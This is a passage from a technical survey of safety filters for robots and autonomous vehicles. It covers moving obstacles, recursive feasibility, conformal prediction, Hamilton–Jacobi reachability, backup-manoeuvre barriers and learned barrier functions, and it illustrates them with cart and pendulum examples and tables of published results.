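For robots that move in two or three dimensions, Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, measures the robot's position relative to the obstacle. In these coordinates, the collision states form a fixed region even though the obstacle moves, so one calculation in advance covers every obstacle of the same type. A neural network learns the result as the distance to the obstacle minus a correction, like the q²/10 in the cart's barrier. The correction is never negative, so the network cannot classify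 a state inside a known obstacle as safe, whatever errors it makes. But it can still underestimate the distance the robot needs to brake or turn, so Derajić calls the learned functions barrier candidates. In simulations and hardware experiments with ground and aerial robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric or hand-designed alternatives.

To handle a varying number of obstacles, Derajić merges one barrier per obstacle into a single function. The merged function can be invalid even if every barrier is exact. Suppose two walls approach the cart from opposite sides at 1 m/s each. The cart could escape either wall alone by driving away from it, so both barriers can be positive even though the cart cannot escape both walls.

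### Jumps in what the sensors report

A robot usually measures obstacles only at discrete times. At each measurement, Matias and Silvestre compute a convex set that is certain to contain the obstacle, given bounds on the sensor noise and on the forces that drive the obstacle. They let this set evolve until the next measurement and build the barrier from the robot's clearance to it. The filter then keeps the robot away from everywhere the obstacle could be.

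The barrier h can jump at the next measurement, and the partial derivative ∂h/∂t does not account for the jump because h is not differentiable there. Derajić points out that meeting the condition under the old barrier therefore does not guarantee that the state lies in the new safe set. If the measurement only narrows down the obstacle's position, the safe set grows, and a robot that was inside it remains inside. But if a cyclist appears from behind a parked van, the safe set shrinks at once, and the robot may already be outside it.

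No choice of barrier can fix this, because the filter cannot react to an obstacle that the sensors have not detected. Derajić therefore requires the sensors and operating speed to keep the robot out of any state from which it could no longer avoid a still unseen obstacle. This requirement is still not enough, because avoiding the new obstacle may conflict with avoiding the known ones.

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) handles hidden moving obstacles by building the constraints from a backup manoeuvre. Between updates, the backup action satisfies every constraint while the system is in the safe set, so the quadratic program has a solution. The paper proves that the system also stays safe across updates if an additional condition holds whenever the prediction jumps.

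### Terminal sets that depend on time

A predictive filter can account for a moving obstacle more directly, by checking each planned state against the obstacle's predicted position at that time. With half-second steps, the approaching wall shrinks the planned gap by an additional 0.5 m per step.

If the designer keeps the old terminal set, in which the cart stands still, the filter can find a plan at one step and have none at the next. For example, a filter that plans four steps ahead finds a plan at 12 m and 10 m/s, because four steps of full braking stop the cart exactly as the wall arrives. The filter executes the first step, which leaves the cart 7.125 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s, and then has to plan four steps again. The best plan now brakes fully for three steps and waits for one, but it is not safe, because the wall moves half a metre past the cart's position during the last step.

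The remedy is to use a separate terminal set T(j) for each time step j. From every state in T(j), some admissible action must lead into T(j + 1), rather than keep the system in the same set. A plan made at step k must end in T(k + N). For the wall with constant speed, T(j) can consist of the states in which the cart reverses at 1 m/s without touching the wall. From 10 m/s, the cart can reach this set in five steps if the gap is at least 12.25 m.

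The proof of recursive feasibility then works as before, as long as the prediction stays the same. The only change is that the action appended to the old plan must take the state from T(k + N) into T(k + N + 1).

A new prediction can invalidate this plan. Suppose the cart starts with exactly 12.25 m and brakes fully, as planned. Half a second later, it is 7.375 m from the wall and moving at 7.5 m/s, and the plan would still prevent a collision if the wall moved as predicted. But if the wall has meanwhile sped up to 2 m/s, the cart needs 9.5²/10 = 9.025 m, so a collision is inevitable.

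Krasowski and colleagues wrote that they knew of no straightforward way to use time-dependent terminal sets without losing their safety guarantee. A proof already existed, but it requires strong assumptions about what the obstacles can do.

### Predictions that may only shrink

In *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020), Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for a controller that follows a reference path among obstacles whose motion is not known in advance. The proof does not depend on the controller's objective, so it also applies to a filter that minimises the distance to a proposed action. Besides standard conditions on the model and the reference path, the proof requires two assumptions.

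The first assumption is that a state allowed at a given moment under one prediction stays allowed at that moment under later ones. Predicting a single path for each obstacle violates this assumption as soon as the obstacle deviates from its path. Batkovic and colleagues instead predict the set of all positions that the obstacle could reach. New measurements can remove positions from the set predicted for a given moment, but they can't add any. Suppose the wall can move at any speed between 0 and 2 m/s. The filter then predicts that in one second it will have advanced by 0 to 2 m. If it has advanced by 0.5 m after half a second, the new prediction for the same moment is 0.5 to 1.5 m, which lies within the old range.

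This nesting holds when the reachable sets and measurements are exact. If the measurements are noisy, or the filter computes the new set with a cruder approximation than before, the new set can extend beyond the old one. The filter can restore the nesting by keeping only the overlap of the two sets, provided that both are certain to contain the obstacle.

The sets of positions that obstacles could occupy keep growing with time and eventually cover every place the machine could be, so no terminal set could be free of collisions forever. Batkovic and colleagues therefore make a second assumption, that there is a set of safe configurations in which, by definition, no obstacle can violate the constraints. Their examples include a robot arm that does not move, a ship docked in a port, and a car parked in a car park or an emergency lane. They note that this condition typically does not come from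 physics. A pedestrian could walk into a parked car, but the model leaves this out because the car would not be responsible.

The usual proof works under both assumptions. The rest of the old plan satisfies the new constraints because they are no stricter, and the plan ends in a safe configuration where the machine can remain. The controller can use more steps to reach this configuration than to optimise performance, so it doesn't have to plan to park soon.

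The assumptions also have to cover obstacles outside the sensors' view. Batkovic and colleagues suggest assuming that a new obstacle could appear at the edge of the sensor range at any time, and never planning a path beyond that edge. This limits the cart's speed, because it must be able to stop before it meets such an obstacle. If its sensors reach 20 m and a wall could appear there moving toward it at 1 m/s, the cart can drive at no more than about 13.2 m/s, compared with 14.1 m/s if walls can't move.

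Many later methods still lack such a proof. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) requires that a robot be able to stop within the space its sensors cover, but the argument assumes that the observed free space does not change. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove feasibility when observations are noisy or change. *HumanHalo* (2025), a method for navigating among people, proves that the next step is safe whenever the optimisation has a solution, but it assumes that a solution will continue to exist. In the experiments, the problem remained solvable in all runs under nominal conditions.

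### Worst-case prediction of lawful motion

A car that allowed for everything other road users could physically do would hardly be able to move. On a two-lane road, it would have to allow for each oncoming driver swerving into its lane. Designers therefore often predict only what the traffic rules permit. This guarantees that the car will not cause a collision while everyone else obeys the rules, which is known as legal safety.

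*Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) applies the 2020 theory to a car among pedestrians. The model represents pavements and crossings as a network of paths. A pedestrian walks along a path at a reference speed, with a bounded deviation in each direction, and tends to return to the middle of the path. If ξ is the largest deviation in speed and K is the rate at which the pedestrian corrects sideways errors, the uncertainty along the path grows by ξ metres forwards and backwards every second, but a pedestrian who starts in the middle never strays more than ξ/K to either side. With ξ = 0.5 m/s and K = 1 per second, the predicted position after four seconds is uncertain by 2 m forwards and backwards but by less than 0.5 m to either side. Where paths branch, the prediction follows every branch.

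The sideways bound allows the car to drive past people on the pavement. It depends on the assumption, which Batkovic and colleagues call "somewhat strict", that pedestrians are rational and follow the road code. The guarantee does not cover someone who steps off the kerb between crossings, because that person is outside the predicted set. The controller adds virtual pedestrians in places hidden from the sensors, such as behind the corner of a building, and predicts their motion in the same way.

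Batkovic and colleagues ran the controller in real time on a test vehicle. This demonstrates that the method is practical, but it cannot show how often real pedestrians leave the predicted sets. Their simulations showed that a controller that violates the assumptions can become unsafe even in simple traffic.

In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020), the controller keeps in reserve a safe sequence of actions that ends in a control-invariant set. The paper proves recursive feasibility, but the proof holds only if the surrounding vehicles obey the traffic rules.

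### Being at rest when a collision happens

Passive safety relaxes the safety rule to allow a collision if the machine is standing still when it happens. The cart at the start of this section, 12 m from the approaching wall at 10 m/s, cannot avoid being hit, but it narrowly satisfies passive safety because it can stop at the moment the wall arrives.

A barrier for passive safety subtracts the cart's stopping distance and the distance that the wall covers while the cart is stopping:

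h = d − v²/10 − cv/5,

where c is the wall's highest possible speed. Full braking takes v/5 seconds and keeps h from falling. Once the cart stands still, nothing more is required of it, so standing still is a valid terminal set again. The filter doesn't need to know where the obstacle will go after the machine has stopped, and the cart needs no free track behind it.

The relaxed rule reduces the required gap by only 0.1 m when the wall moves slowly. When the wall approaches at 10 m/s, the cart needs a gap of 30 m to be passively safe and 40 m to avoid contact.

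Passive safety suits a slow warehouse robot, because a person who bumps into it while it is stationary is unlikely to be badly hurt. It is a poor criterion for a car on a motorway, because stopping in the fast lane would satisfy it. Batkovic and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the designer restrict where the machine may stop. The filter must then guarantee that the machine can always reach a permitted stopping place, which is harder than guaranteeing only that it can stop.

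Krasowski and colleagues observe that practical systems often weaken their safety rules in one of these two ways, and that unavoidable violations caused by others then do not count as unsafe. Such a guarantee is about who is at fault, so how well it protects the people involved depends on how often others break the rules.

### Statistical guarantees from conformal prediction

A designer can measure how wrong predictions of obstacles' motion usually are, instead of assuming limits on how the obstacles can move. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into regions that contain an obstacle's true position with a chosen probability. It does not require the errors to follow a particular distribution, such as a normal distribution.

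Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, use it as follows:

1. Train a neural network to predict the paths of the other agents.
2. Run the network on n new recorded trajectories and note how far each prediction was from the true position, separately for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on.
3. For each number of steps ahead, sort the n errors and append an infinite one. Take the p-th smallest as the radius C of the region around future predictions, where p is (n + 1)(1 − δ′) rounded up.

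If the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The error is therefore at most C with probability at least p/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ′. To cover all T steps, Strawn and colleagues set δ′ = δ/T, so the chance that any of the T errors exceeds its radius is at most δ.

The filter is trained to keep the robot at least C plus a safety distance from every predicted position, while staying close to the path that the agent's own policy would take over the next seven steps. The filter is a neural network, and its training replaces the hard constraint with a penalty, so it may violate the constraint. Strawn and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only if the trained filter achieves its objective.

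The table shows results from tests of the filter in a simulator where robots cross each other's paths. Each controller had 1,000 runs with four other agents. GA3C is a learned policy, and ORCA is a more cautious method based on geometric rules.

| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
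| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter removed about 80% of GA3C's collisions but made journeys slightly longer. With a version that assumed normally distributed errors, the robot stayed farther from the other agents and took 10 seconds on average to reach the goal.

The 10 collisions in 1,000 runs match the chosen risk of δ = 0.01, but the published settings do not guarantee a collision risk of at most 1% over a whole run. With 80 steps and 1,000 calibration trajectories, the formula gives p = 1,001, which selects the infinite error appended to the list. A finite radius would require at least 7,999 trajectories. The regions in the experiments were finite, so the calibration must have been looser than the formula requires. The drop in collisions is good empirical evidence that the filter helps in this simulator.

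### Agents that react to one another

Strawn and colleagues also assume that the robot's actions do not change how the others move, which is doubtful whenever people or robots make way for each other. If the filter makes the robot behave differently from the traffic in the recorded data, others will respond differently, and the errors in predicting their motion may grow. To test the assumption, Strawn and colleagues grouped trajectories by how close the agents came to each other. The distribution of errors was nearly the same in the three groups with distances below 3.5 m and slightly different in the group above. This suggests that close encounters did not make the agents less predictable. However, all the other agents used the same learned policy, and real pedestrians may be less consistent.

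Worst-case guarantees depend less on how obstacles react to the robot. If a pedestrian's speed never exceeds 2 m/s, the predicted set contains every path the pedestrian could take, whatever the reason. Derajić's calculation even allows an adversary to respond instantly to the robot's action, but not to anticipate it, so the result also holds against anyone with less information. Batkovic and colleagues let the predicted sets depend on the vehicle's plan, for example to model a pedestrian who changes course because the car does not yield. They leave open whether anyone can derive such a model reliably and whether using it is desirable.

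Agents must keep a larger gap if their filters don't assume that others will cooperate. Suppose two carts approach each other on the same track at 10 m/s each. If each must avoid contact even when the other keeps its speed, they need a gap of 40 m. If both are certain to brake fully, 20 m is enough. The smaller gap is safe only if both filters act as assumed, so worn brakes or a different rule on one cart would invalidate the guarantee for both.

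A crowd may not have room for the larger gaps. When every agent avoids everywhere the others might go, the predicted sets can block all the ways forward. The agents then slow down or stop, which keeps them safe but prevents them from reaching their goals. Strawn and colleagues call this the freezing robot problem.

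## Why do the filters reject safe actions, and how can that be reduced?

A filter can reject a safe action because its certified set leaves out states from which the system could stay safe, or because the filter intervenes while the system is still well inside that set. Margins for disturbances make both problems worse, and replacing a non-convex set of safe actions with a half-space excludes more of them. But both problems also occur with a perfect model and a convex set of safe actions.

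Suppose the cart travels at 10 m/s towards a fixed wall and the agent proposes to coast. For each filter, the table lists the smallest gap to the wall that it certifies as safe at this speed, and the smallest gap at which it lets the cart coast. The predictive filters use half-second steps, and their plans must end with the cart stopped.

| Filter | Smallest certified gap | Coasting allowed from |
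|---|---|---|
| Largest safe set, intervention only at its edge | 10 m | 10 m |
| Barrier d − v²/10, γ = 2 | 10 m | 15 m |
| Barrier d − v²/10, γ = 1 | 10 m | 20 m |
| Barrier d − v²/8, γ = 2 | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| Predictive, 5 steps or more | 10 m | 15 m |
| Predictive, 4 steps | 10 m | never |
| Predictive, 3 steps | none | never |

For a CBF, the barrier function h determines which states are certified as safe, and γ determines how early the filter intervenes. Assuming weaker brakes adds 2.5 m to the smallest gap certified as safe, and changing γ can't remove that extra distance. Under either braking assumption, the filter lets a cart moving at speed v coast whenever h is at least v/γ.

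A predictive filter has no decay rate, but a short horizon can cause both problems. The cart needs four steps to stop from 10 m/s, so a three-step filter cannot certify any gap as safe. A four-step filter certifies every gap of 10 m or more but always forces full braking. A fifth step solves the problem, as would a larger terminal set. The remaining 5 m is the distance the cart covers while it holds the action for half a second.

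### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability as a yardstick

To find out how much a filter gives away, an engineer needs the largest control-invariant set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes it for systems with few state variables. The method gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

V(x) = the maximum, over all admissible action sequences, of the smallest future margin.

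The margin is the distance to the nearest forbidden state, and it is negative inside the forbidden region. For the cart moving towards the wall, the best sequence is full braking, so V = d − v²/10. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set. Wabersich and colleagues note that the set of states with V ≥ ε is also control-invariant for any positive ε, which lets a designer keep a reserve for numerical errors.

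If f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under the action u, then V satisfies

0 = min{ margin(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V·f(x, u) }.

Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the smallest margin is the present one, as when the cart stands still or moves away from the wall, V equals the margin and the first term is zero. If the smallest margin still lies ahead, as when the cart moves towards the wall, the best action can hold V constant but cannot raise it, so the second term is zero.

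The usual algorithms solve this equation on a grid of states. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points for their pendulum, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables would have a trillion points. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues considered grids unsuitable for a rocket with six state variables that had to reach its landing pad (*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, 2023). They trained a neural network to approximate V instead, which took about two hours on a high-end graphics card. Tests on sampled states bounded the error with high confidence, but not with certainty.

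Once V is known, a filter can pass every proposed action until V falls to zero and then execute the action that raises V fastest. No safe filter can intervene later than this. However, the corrective action usually lies at the limit of what the actuators can do, so the filter tends to switch abruptly between the proposal and an extreme correction. Borquez and colleagues get smoother behaviour by computing all the actions that preserve safety in a given state and projecting the proposal onto a chosen subset of them. Some early intervention is therefore deliberate, because it makes control smoother.

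### Five filters on the same pendulum

Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods on their simulated inverted pendulum, which has a mass of 2 kg, a length of 1 m, and a motor that can supply at most 3 N·m in either direction. The proposed torque changed direction every two seconds during the six seconds of extreme proposals, and the run ended at ten seconds. They scored each filter by adding up the difference between proposed and executed torque over time.

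The tests compared a switching filter, a CBF filter, a Hamilton–Jacobi filter, and predictive filters with horizons of 2 and 20 steps of 0.05 seconds each. The benchmark was the ideal filter, computed using all future proposals.

Their published parameters allow the certified sets to be compared by a single number. Near upright, the angle θ accelerates at roughly 10θ + u/2, where u is the torque, so the quantity q = θ + θ̇/√10 changes at the rate √10·q + u/(2√10). If q exceeds 0.15, it keeps growing even under the full torque of −3 N·m, and the pendulum falls. The largest q that a filter certifies therefore shows how close to falling the filter lets the pendulum get.

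| Filter | Largest certified q | Total deviation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.07 | among the largest | simple test and formula |
| CBF | 0.14 | in between | small quadratic program |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | about 0.15 | among the smallest | a minute in advance, then a look-up |
| Predictive, 2 steps | about 0.10 | largest | nonlinear optimisation at every step |
| Predictive, 20 steps | about 0.15 | smallest of the five | larger nonlinear optimisation at every step |
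| Ideal | not applicable | far smaller | one optimisation over the whole run, with all proposals known |

Wabersich and colleagues had shrunk the Hamilton–Jacobi set with ε = 0.02 to allow for grid errors, so the 20-step filter's set contained it. In general, the methods with the largest sets changed the proposed actions least.

A filter with a larger set can still deviate more. The two-step filter deviated more than the CBF, even though its terminal ellipse covers about 23% of the allowed states and the CBF's covers about 19%. The two-step filter's ellipse is long but narrow along q, the direction that matters, where it reaches only 0.09. Planning two steps ahead extends that range only slightly.

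The CBF also intervened early because Wabersich and colleagues set its decay rate to 0.2, although their validity test permits rates up to 2. With the pendulum at rest 0.05 radians from upright, a rate of 0.2 requires a torque of −0.74 N·m or less, which pushes the pendulum back, while a rate of 2 would allow up to +1.6 N·m. So part of the CBF's deviation comes from this setting, and a different rate could have changed its score.

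The ideal filter beat the others by much more than they differed from one another. When the pendulum leans by 0.15 radians, full torque towards upright balances gravity, which may be why the ideal filter's early intervention works. If the filter gets the pendulum close to that position by the time the proposed torque reverses, the reversed torque holds the pendulum up for a while and the filter has nothing to correct.

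So a perfect safe set would have recovered only a small part of the loss in this test. A designer who knows the upcoming proposals, for instance from a script, can gain more by adding them to a predictive filter's objective. The comparison used one two-variable system without disturbances and one deliberately adversarial sequence of proposals, so its ranking may not hold for other machines.

### Turning a known safe set into a barrier

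If a system is small enough for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the designer can combine the large safe set from reachability with a CBF's smooth corrections. Wabersich and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The designer can fit a piecewise polynomial to the boundary of the largest safe set and use it as h, or add the decay term α to the Hamilton–Jacobi equation so that its solution is a barrier function. Both methods require a grid computation.

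*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* avoids the grid for linear systems. It starts from any bounded, convex control-invariant set Ω with the origin in its interior. For a state x, let c(x) be the smallest factor by which Ω must be scaled to contain x. The barrier is

h(x) = 1 − c(x),

which is 1 at the origin, 0 on the edge of Ω and negative outside. This barrier keeps the exact shape of Ω, whereas fitting an ellipse inside would lose the corners.

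The barrier h is valid because scaling the state and action of a linear system scales the next state by the same factor. If the action u keeps the state y inside Ω, then the action c·u keeps the state c·y inside the scaled set cΩ. The scaled action is also within the limits, because the set of admissible actions is convex and contains zero. Every state in Ω therefore has an admissible action that does not reduce h.

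At each step, the filter requires the next value of h to be at least 1 − s times the current one, where s is between 0 and 1. With s = 1, the filter rejects an action only if it would take the next state outside Ω. A smaller s makes the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly. If Ω has flat faces, the filter is a quadratic program with one more variable than the plain projection.

The designer still has to compute Ω. For a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, a standard method for finding the largest set had not finished after 24 hours. A method that builds a smaller set from 50 line segments took about a second, and the resulting filter needed 3.4 milliseconds per step on average. For an electric motor with two state variables, engineers solved the quadratic program in advance and stored the solution as formulas for 127 regions. Evaluating the stored solution took at most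 28 of the 150 microseconds available.

A modified design can also return the system to Ω after it leaves. The designer computes a larger set that stays invariant under an artificial disturbance and uses a shrunken copy of it as Ω. The control authority reserved for the disturbance can bring the system back from anywhere in the larger set. But a smaller Ω makes the filter reject more states in normal operation.

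Ω can also be the set of states from which a linear predictive filter can find a plan. Scaling every limit in the planning problem by c scales this set by c, so the designer doesn't need an explicit description of the set. This choice combines the large set of a predictive filter with the adjustable s, but the filter has to solve a planning problem at every step.

### Barriers from a simulated manoeuvre

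Nonlinear systems do not scale in this way, but a designer can still define h as the smallest margin reached during a known evasive manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called a backup CBF, which adds a small terminal set that the system never leaves under the manoeuvre's control law, called the backup policy. The filter simulates this policy for a fixed time and sets h to the smaller of two values, the smallest margin along the way and the margin by which the simulation ends inside the terminal set.

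The states with h ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set, which grows with the length of the simulation. The filter uses the backup policy only to define this set, and it still executes whichever action satisfying the barrier condition is closest to the proposed one.

The size of the safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre. If the cart's backup policy brakes at only 3 m/s², h becomes d − v²/6, and the smallest gap certified as safe at 10 m/s grows from 10 m to 16.7 m, even though the cart can brake harder. Wabersich and colleagues cite a comparison in which a well-designed backup policy produced a safe set close to the largest control-invariant set. They also report that a backup CBF kept a racing drone inside a virtual fence at 100 km/h, using only the drone's own sensors and computer.

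The smallest margin along a trajectory has no well-defined slope when the time at which it occurs jumps from one moment to another. Backup CBFs therefore impose the barrier condition separately on the margin at each simulated moment, which is stricter. For the cart, the margin τ seconds into full braking is d − vτ + 2.5τ². At 12 m and 10 m/s, the margin after one second is 4.5 m. With γ = 1, this margin may shrink by at most 4.5 m/s, but even under full braking it shrinks by 5 m/s, so the quadratic program has no solution. The single barrier d − v²/10 would require braking of at least 4 m/s², which the cart can do. With γ = 2, the program has a solution, but the cart must brake at about 3.3 m/s² or more, compared with 3 m/s² under the single barrier.

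*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use a terminal set. Its policy CBF is the smallest margin over the whole future under a fixed policy. In theory, any policy gives a valid barrier, but the barrier from a poor policy certifies only a small set. In practice, the filter simulates the policy for a limited time, and the barrier is valid if the smallest margin always occurs before the simulation ends.

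This filter is unsafe if its simulation is too short. A cart braking fully from 10 m/s covers 7.5 m in the first second and needs 10 m to stop, so a one-second simulation would wrongly certify a gap of 8 m. Knoedler and colleagues saw this error with a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When the filter simulated only five seconds ahead, it certified states from which it then failed to keep the vehicle safe. Simulating ten seconds ahead worked about as well as thirty. If a filter uses a terminal set instead, too short a horizon makes it more conservative but not unsafe.

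The simulation's time steps can also distort the slope of h. Suppose the cart brakes from 7 m/s and the filter checks the gap once a second. The cart comes closest to the wall after 1.4 seconds, but the filter uses the gap at one second, so it underestimates the effect of a change in speed by nearly a third. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the sampled margins and use its minimum, which removes the error in a case as simple as this one.

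To allow for disturbances, the robust filter simulates the policy under randomly chosen disturbance histories and uses the worst result. This protects against the sampled histories, but not every possible one. In a test on a small quadcopter, the filter used 64 histories of five seconds each and updated 100 times a second on a laptop. The quadcopter flew six random paths near an obstacle. With a decay parameter of 5, it collided every time with a filter that ignored disturbances and never with the robust one. The robust filter was also safe at every other decay parameter tested, so in these flights a designer could have chosen a high one to avoid early intervention.

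Both kinds of barrier need only forward simulation and a small quadratic program. A predictive filter has to solve a planning problem that may be non-convex, but it can search for a better manoeuvre in each situation.

### When the backup manoeuvre is the wrong test

Suppose a car is driving in a clear motorway lane, and its backup manoeuvre is to move two lanes over into an empty lane. Another car is in the lane between, so starting the manoeuvre now would be dangerous. Driving straight on is safe, and the manoeuvre will be possible in a few seconds, but a filter that checks only whether the backup would work now overrides the agent. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup".

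Unlike backup CBFs, two other filters execute either the agent's action or the backup policy's, never anything in between. The first, model predictive shielding, simulates the agent for one update interval, followed by the backup policy. If this trajectory is safe and ends in the terminal set, the filter passes the agent's action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy. The second, gatekeeper, runs the same test for many possible times of switching to the backup policy, from zero up to a chosen horizon, and lets the agent continue if any positive switching time passes.

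Kim and colleagues prove two results about the states in which each filter leaves the agent alone:

- Wherever model predictive shielding leaves the agent alone, so does gatekeeper, because one update interval is among the switching times that gatekeeper tries.
- If a backup CBF leaves the agent alone in a state and in all nearby states of its certified set, gatekeeper does too. The agent then stays in the certified set for at least a short time, and the backup policy works from wherever it ends up.

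The second result does not cover states on the edge of the region where the backup CBF is inactive, because the agent might need a correction an instant later. It also allows the switching time to be arbitrarily short, but the implementation tries only whole multiples of the update interval.

Kim and colleagues then simulated two tasks, with five runs of each. In the first, a robot has to get through a corridor with an obstacle as wide as the corridor itself. The obstacle travels at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears after each pass. The backup policy drives the robot into a side pocket, or keeps it at the goal once there. The second task is the motorway scene above. The table shows how often each filter left the agent's action unchanged and how long the filter took per step.

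| Filter | Unchanged, corridor | Reached the goal | Unchanged, motorway | Time per step, corridor | Time per step, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 ms | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 ms | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.9 ms | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, tests run in parallel | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 1.3 ms | 3.0 ms |

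In the corridor, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then drove to the goal, because the filter could certify a plan that switched to the backup policy only later. The vehicle completed the motorway task with every filter, but the backup CBF and model predictive shielding forced an unnecessary lane change.

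Comparing filters by the share of actions they leave unchanged puts the backup CBF at a disadvantage, because a tiny correction counts as much as a complete override. Its failure to reach the goal is stronger evidence that it is too restrictive, although the scenes were designed to expose this weakness.

Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on predicting what the agent will do next. In the corridor, it simulated the agent's policy and the obstacle up to ten seconds ahead. The filter can do this if the agent is a program it can run, but not if the agent is a human driver. If the horizon is short or the filter tries only a few switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A poor backup policy limits all three filters.

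### Using the plan's violation as a barrier

A predictive filter does not depend on a fixed manoeuvre, but it cannot find a plan when a disturbance pushes the system out of its safe set. Softening the limits lets it find one, but that plan may not return the system to the safe set. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) changes the softened planning problem so that the system does return, and shows that the problem's optimal value is then a control barrier function.

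For each state, their function gives the smallest weighted total violation that any plan from that state can achieve. It is zero throughout the safe set, where a plan without violations exists, and positive elsewhere, so its sign convention is the reverse of h's. Because the function is constant within the safe set, the filter doesn't need to limit how quickly the agent uses up a margin, and there is no decay rate to choose. The filter intervenes only if no plan without violations can begin with the proposed action.

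Recovery requires two changes to the planning problem. The first is to tighten the limits slightly with each step of the plan. Suppose the limits tighten by 0.01 per step, and the best plan exceeds a limit by 0.05 three steps ahead. One step later, the same planned state is only two steps ahead, where the limit is 0.01 looser, so the violation is now 0.04. Without the tightening, it would still be 0.05, with no guarantee that it would shrink.

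The second change handles plans that end outside the terminal set by requiring that set to have its own discrete-time CBF, which guarantees that some action brings the end of the plan closer to the set. The planning problem gives violations at the end of the plan a large weight, so that this progress outweighs any new violations earlier in the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the total violation then shrinks towards zero when the system starts from any state in a region around the safe set, if the model is correct and no further disturbances occur.

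The terminal barrier can be simple and cover only a small region, because planning extends that region. In one example, a linear system with two state variables and a horizon of 20 steps, the safe set covered almost all the allowed states despite the tightened constraints. In another, a simulated car travelling at about 5 m/s had to stay within two metres of the centre line, and it returned to the safe set from the most extreme starting states in the region.

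The filter has to solve two optimisation problems at every step. It first finds the smallest possible violation, then finds the action closest to the agent's proposed action that does not increase that violation. The first problem does not depend on the proposed action, so the filter can solve it while the agent is still computing. For a nonlinear system, both problems can be hard to solve in time. The filter also guarantees only that the system will return eventually, which helps when a car has strayed too far from the centre line but not when a cart has already hit the wall.

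### Learning the planner's answer in advance

The predictive barrier is continuous, so a neural network can learn it from planning problems solved in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest this as a way to avoid planning while the machine runs. However, the network's errors weaken the guarantee. For the set-based version, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* states that if the error is bounded, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the bound.

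The gain in speed can also be small. In that study's simulation of a car's steering, the network evaluated the barrier 128 times faster than the exact method, but the filter had to evaluate it for 128 candidate steering commands at every step. The filter using the network took 5.47 milliseconds per step, compared with 5.95 for the exact filter.

A learned barrier is usually a complicated function of the next state, so finding the closest safe action becomes a non-convex problem. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, avoid this by learning a function Q(x, u) of both the current state and the action, which estimates the barrier's value after the action. They restrict it to the form

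Q(x, u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)u + uᵀQ₃(x)u,

where neural networks supply q₁, q₂ and Q₃, and Q₃ is positive semidefinite. The filter allows an action if Q(x, u) ≤ 0. However complicated the networks are, this set of actions is convex for any given state.

The training data come from planning problems that start from a simple barrier with a small safe set. He et al. prove that the certified set never shrinks as the horizon grows. To absorb learning errors, they tighten each plan's limits by λ per step. If the error of Q never exceeds λ/2, and the filter's test is adjusted to match, the system stays safe and the filter always finds an action. A larger error requires a larger λ, which shrinks the certified set.

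A test of the method used a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, with 551 starting states near the edge of the certified set. Without a filter, an agent trained to imitate MPC kept the pendulum safe for 64% of these starting states. A learned filter raised this to only 70% without a margin for errors, but to 100% with one. Two other agents also reached 100% with the margin. The filtered agents needed about 1 millisecond per step, compared with about 38 milliseconds for an MPC controller that was safe in every run.

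He and colleagues also tried networks without the quadratic restriction, which can represent the barrier more accurately. Even with the margin, these filters kept the pendulum safe from only 92 to 97% of the starting states, because the solver did not always find the best solution to the resulting non-convex problem.

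## What happens when the safe actions do not form a convex set?

In a test by He and colleagues, some filters failed because a complicated learned function made the set of permitted actions non-convex. A single obstacle, such as a tree in a car's path, can also make the set non-convex.

### A robot and a disc

A robot at the origin chooses a velocity u = (u_x, u_y), in metres per second, and reaches it instantly. An obstacle in the shape of a disc with a radius of 1 m is centred at (2, 0). The filter updates once a second.

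Suppose the filter checks only where the robot will be after one second. A velocity u is then safe if the point u lies outside the disc. The agent proposes (2, 0.01), which would put the robot almost at the disc's centre, and the closest safe velocity is (2, 1). If the agent proposes (2, −0.01) instead, the closest safe velocity is (2, −1). A change of 0.02 m/s in the proposal changes the executed action by 2 m/s. If the safe set were convex, the executed action would change by at most 0.02 m/s, because the closest point in a convex set never moves further than the proposal does.

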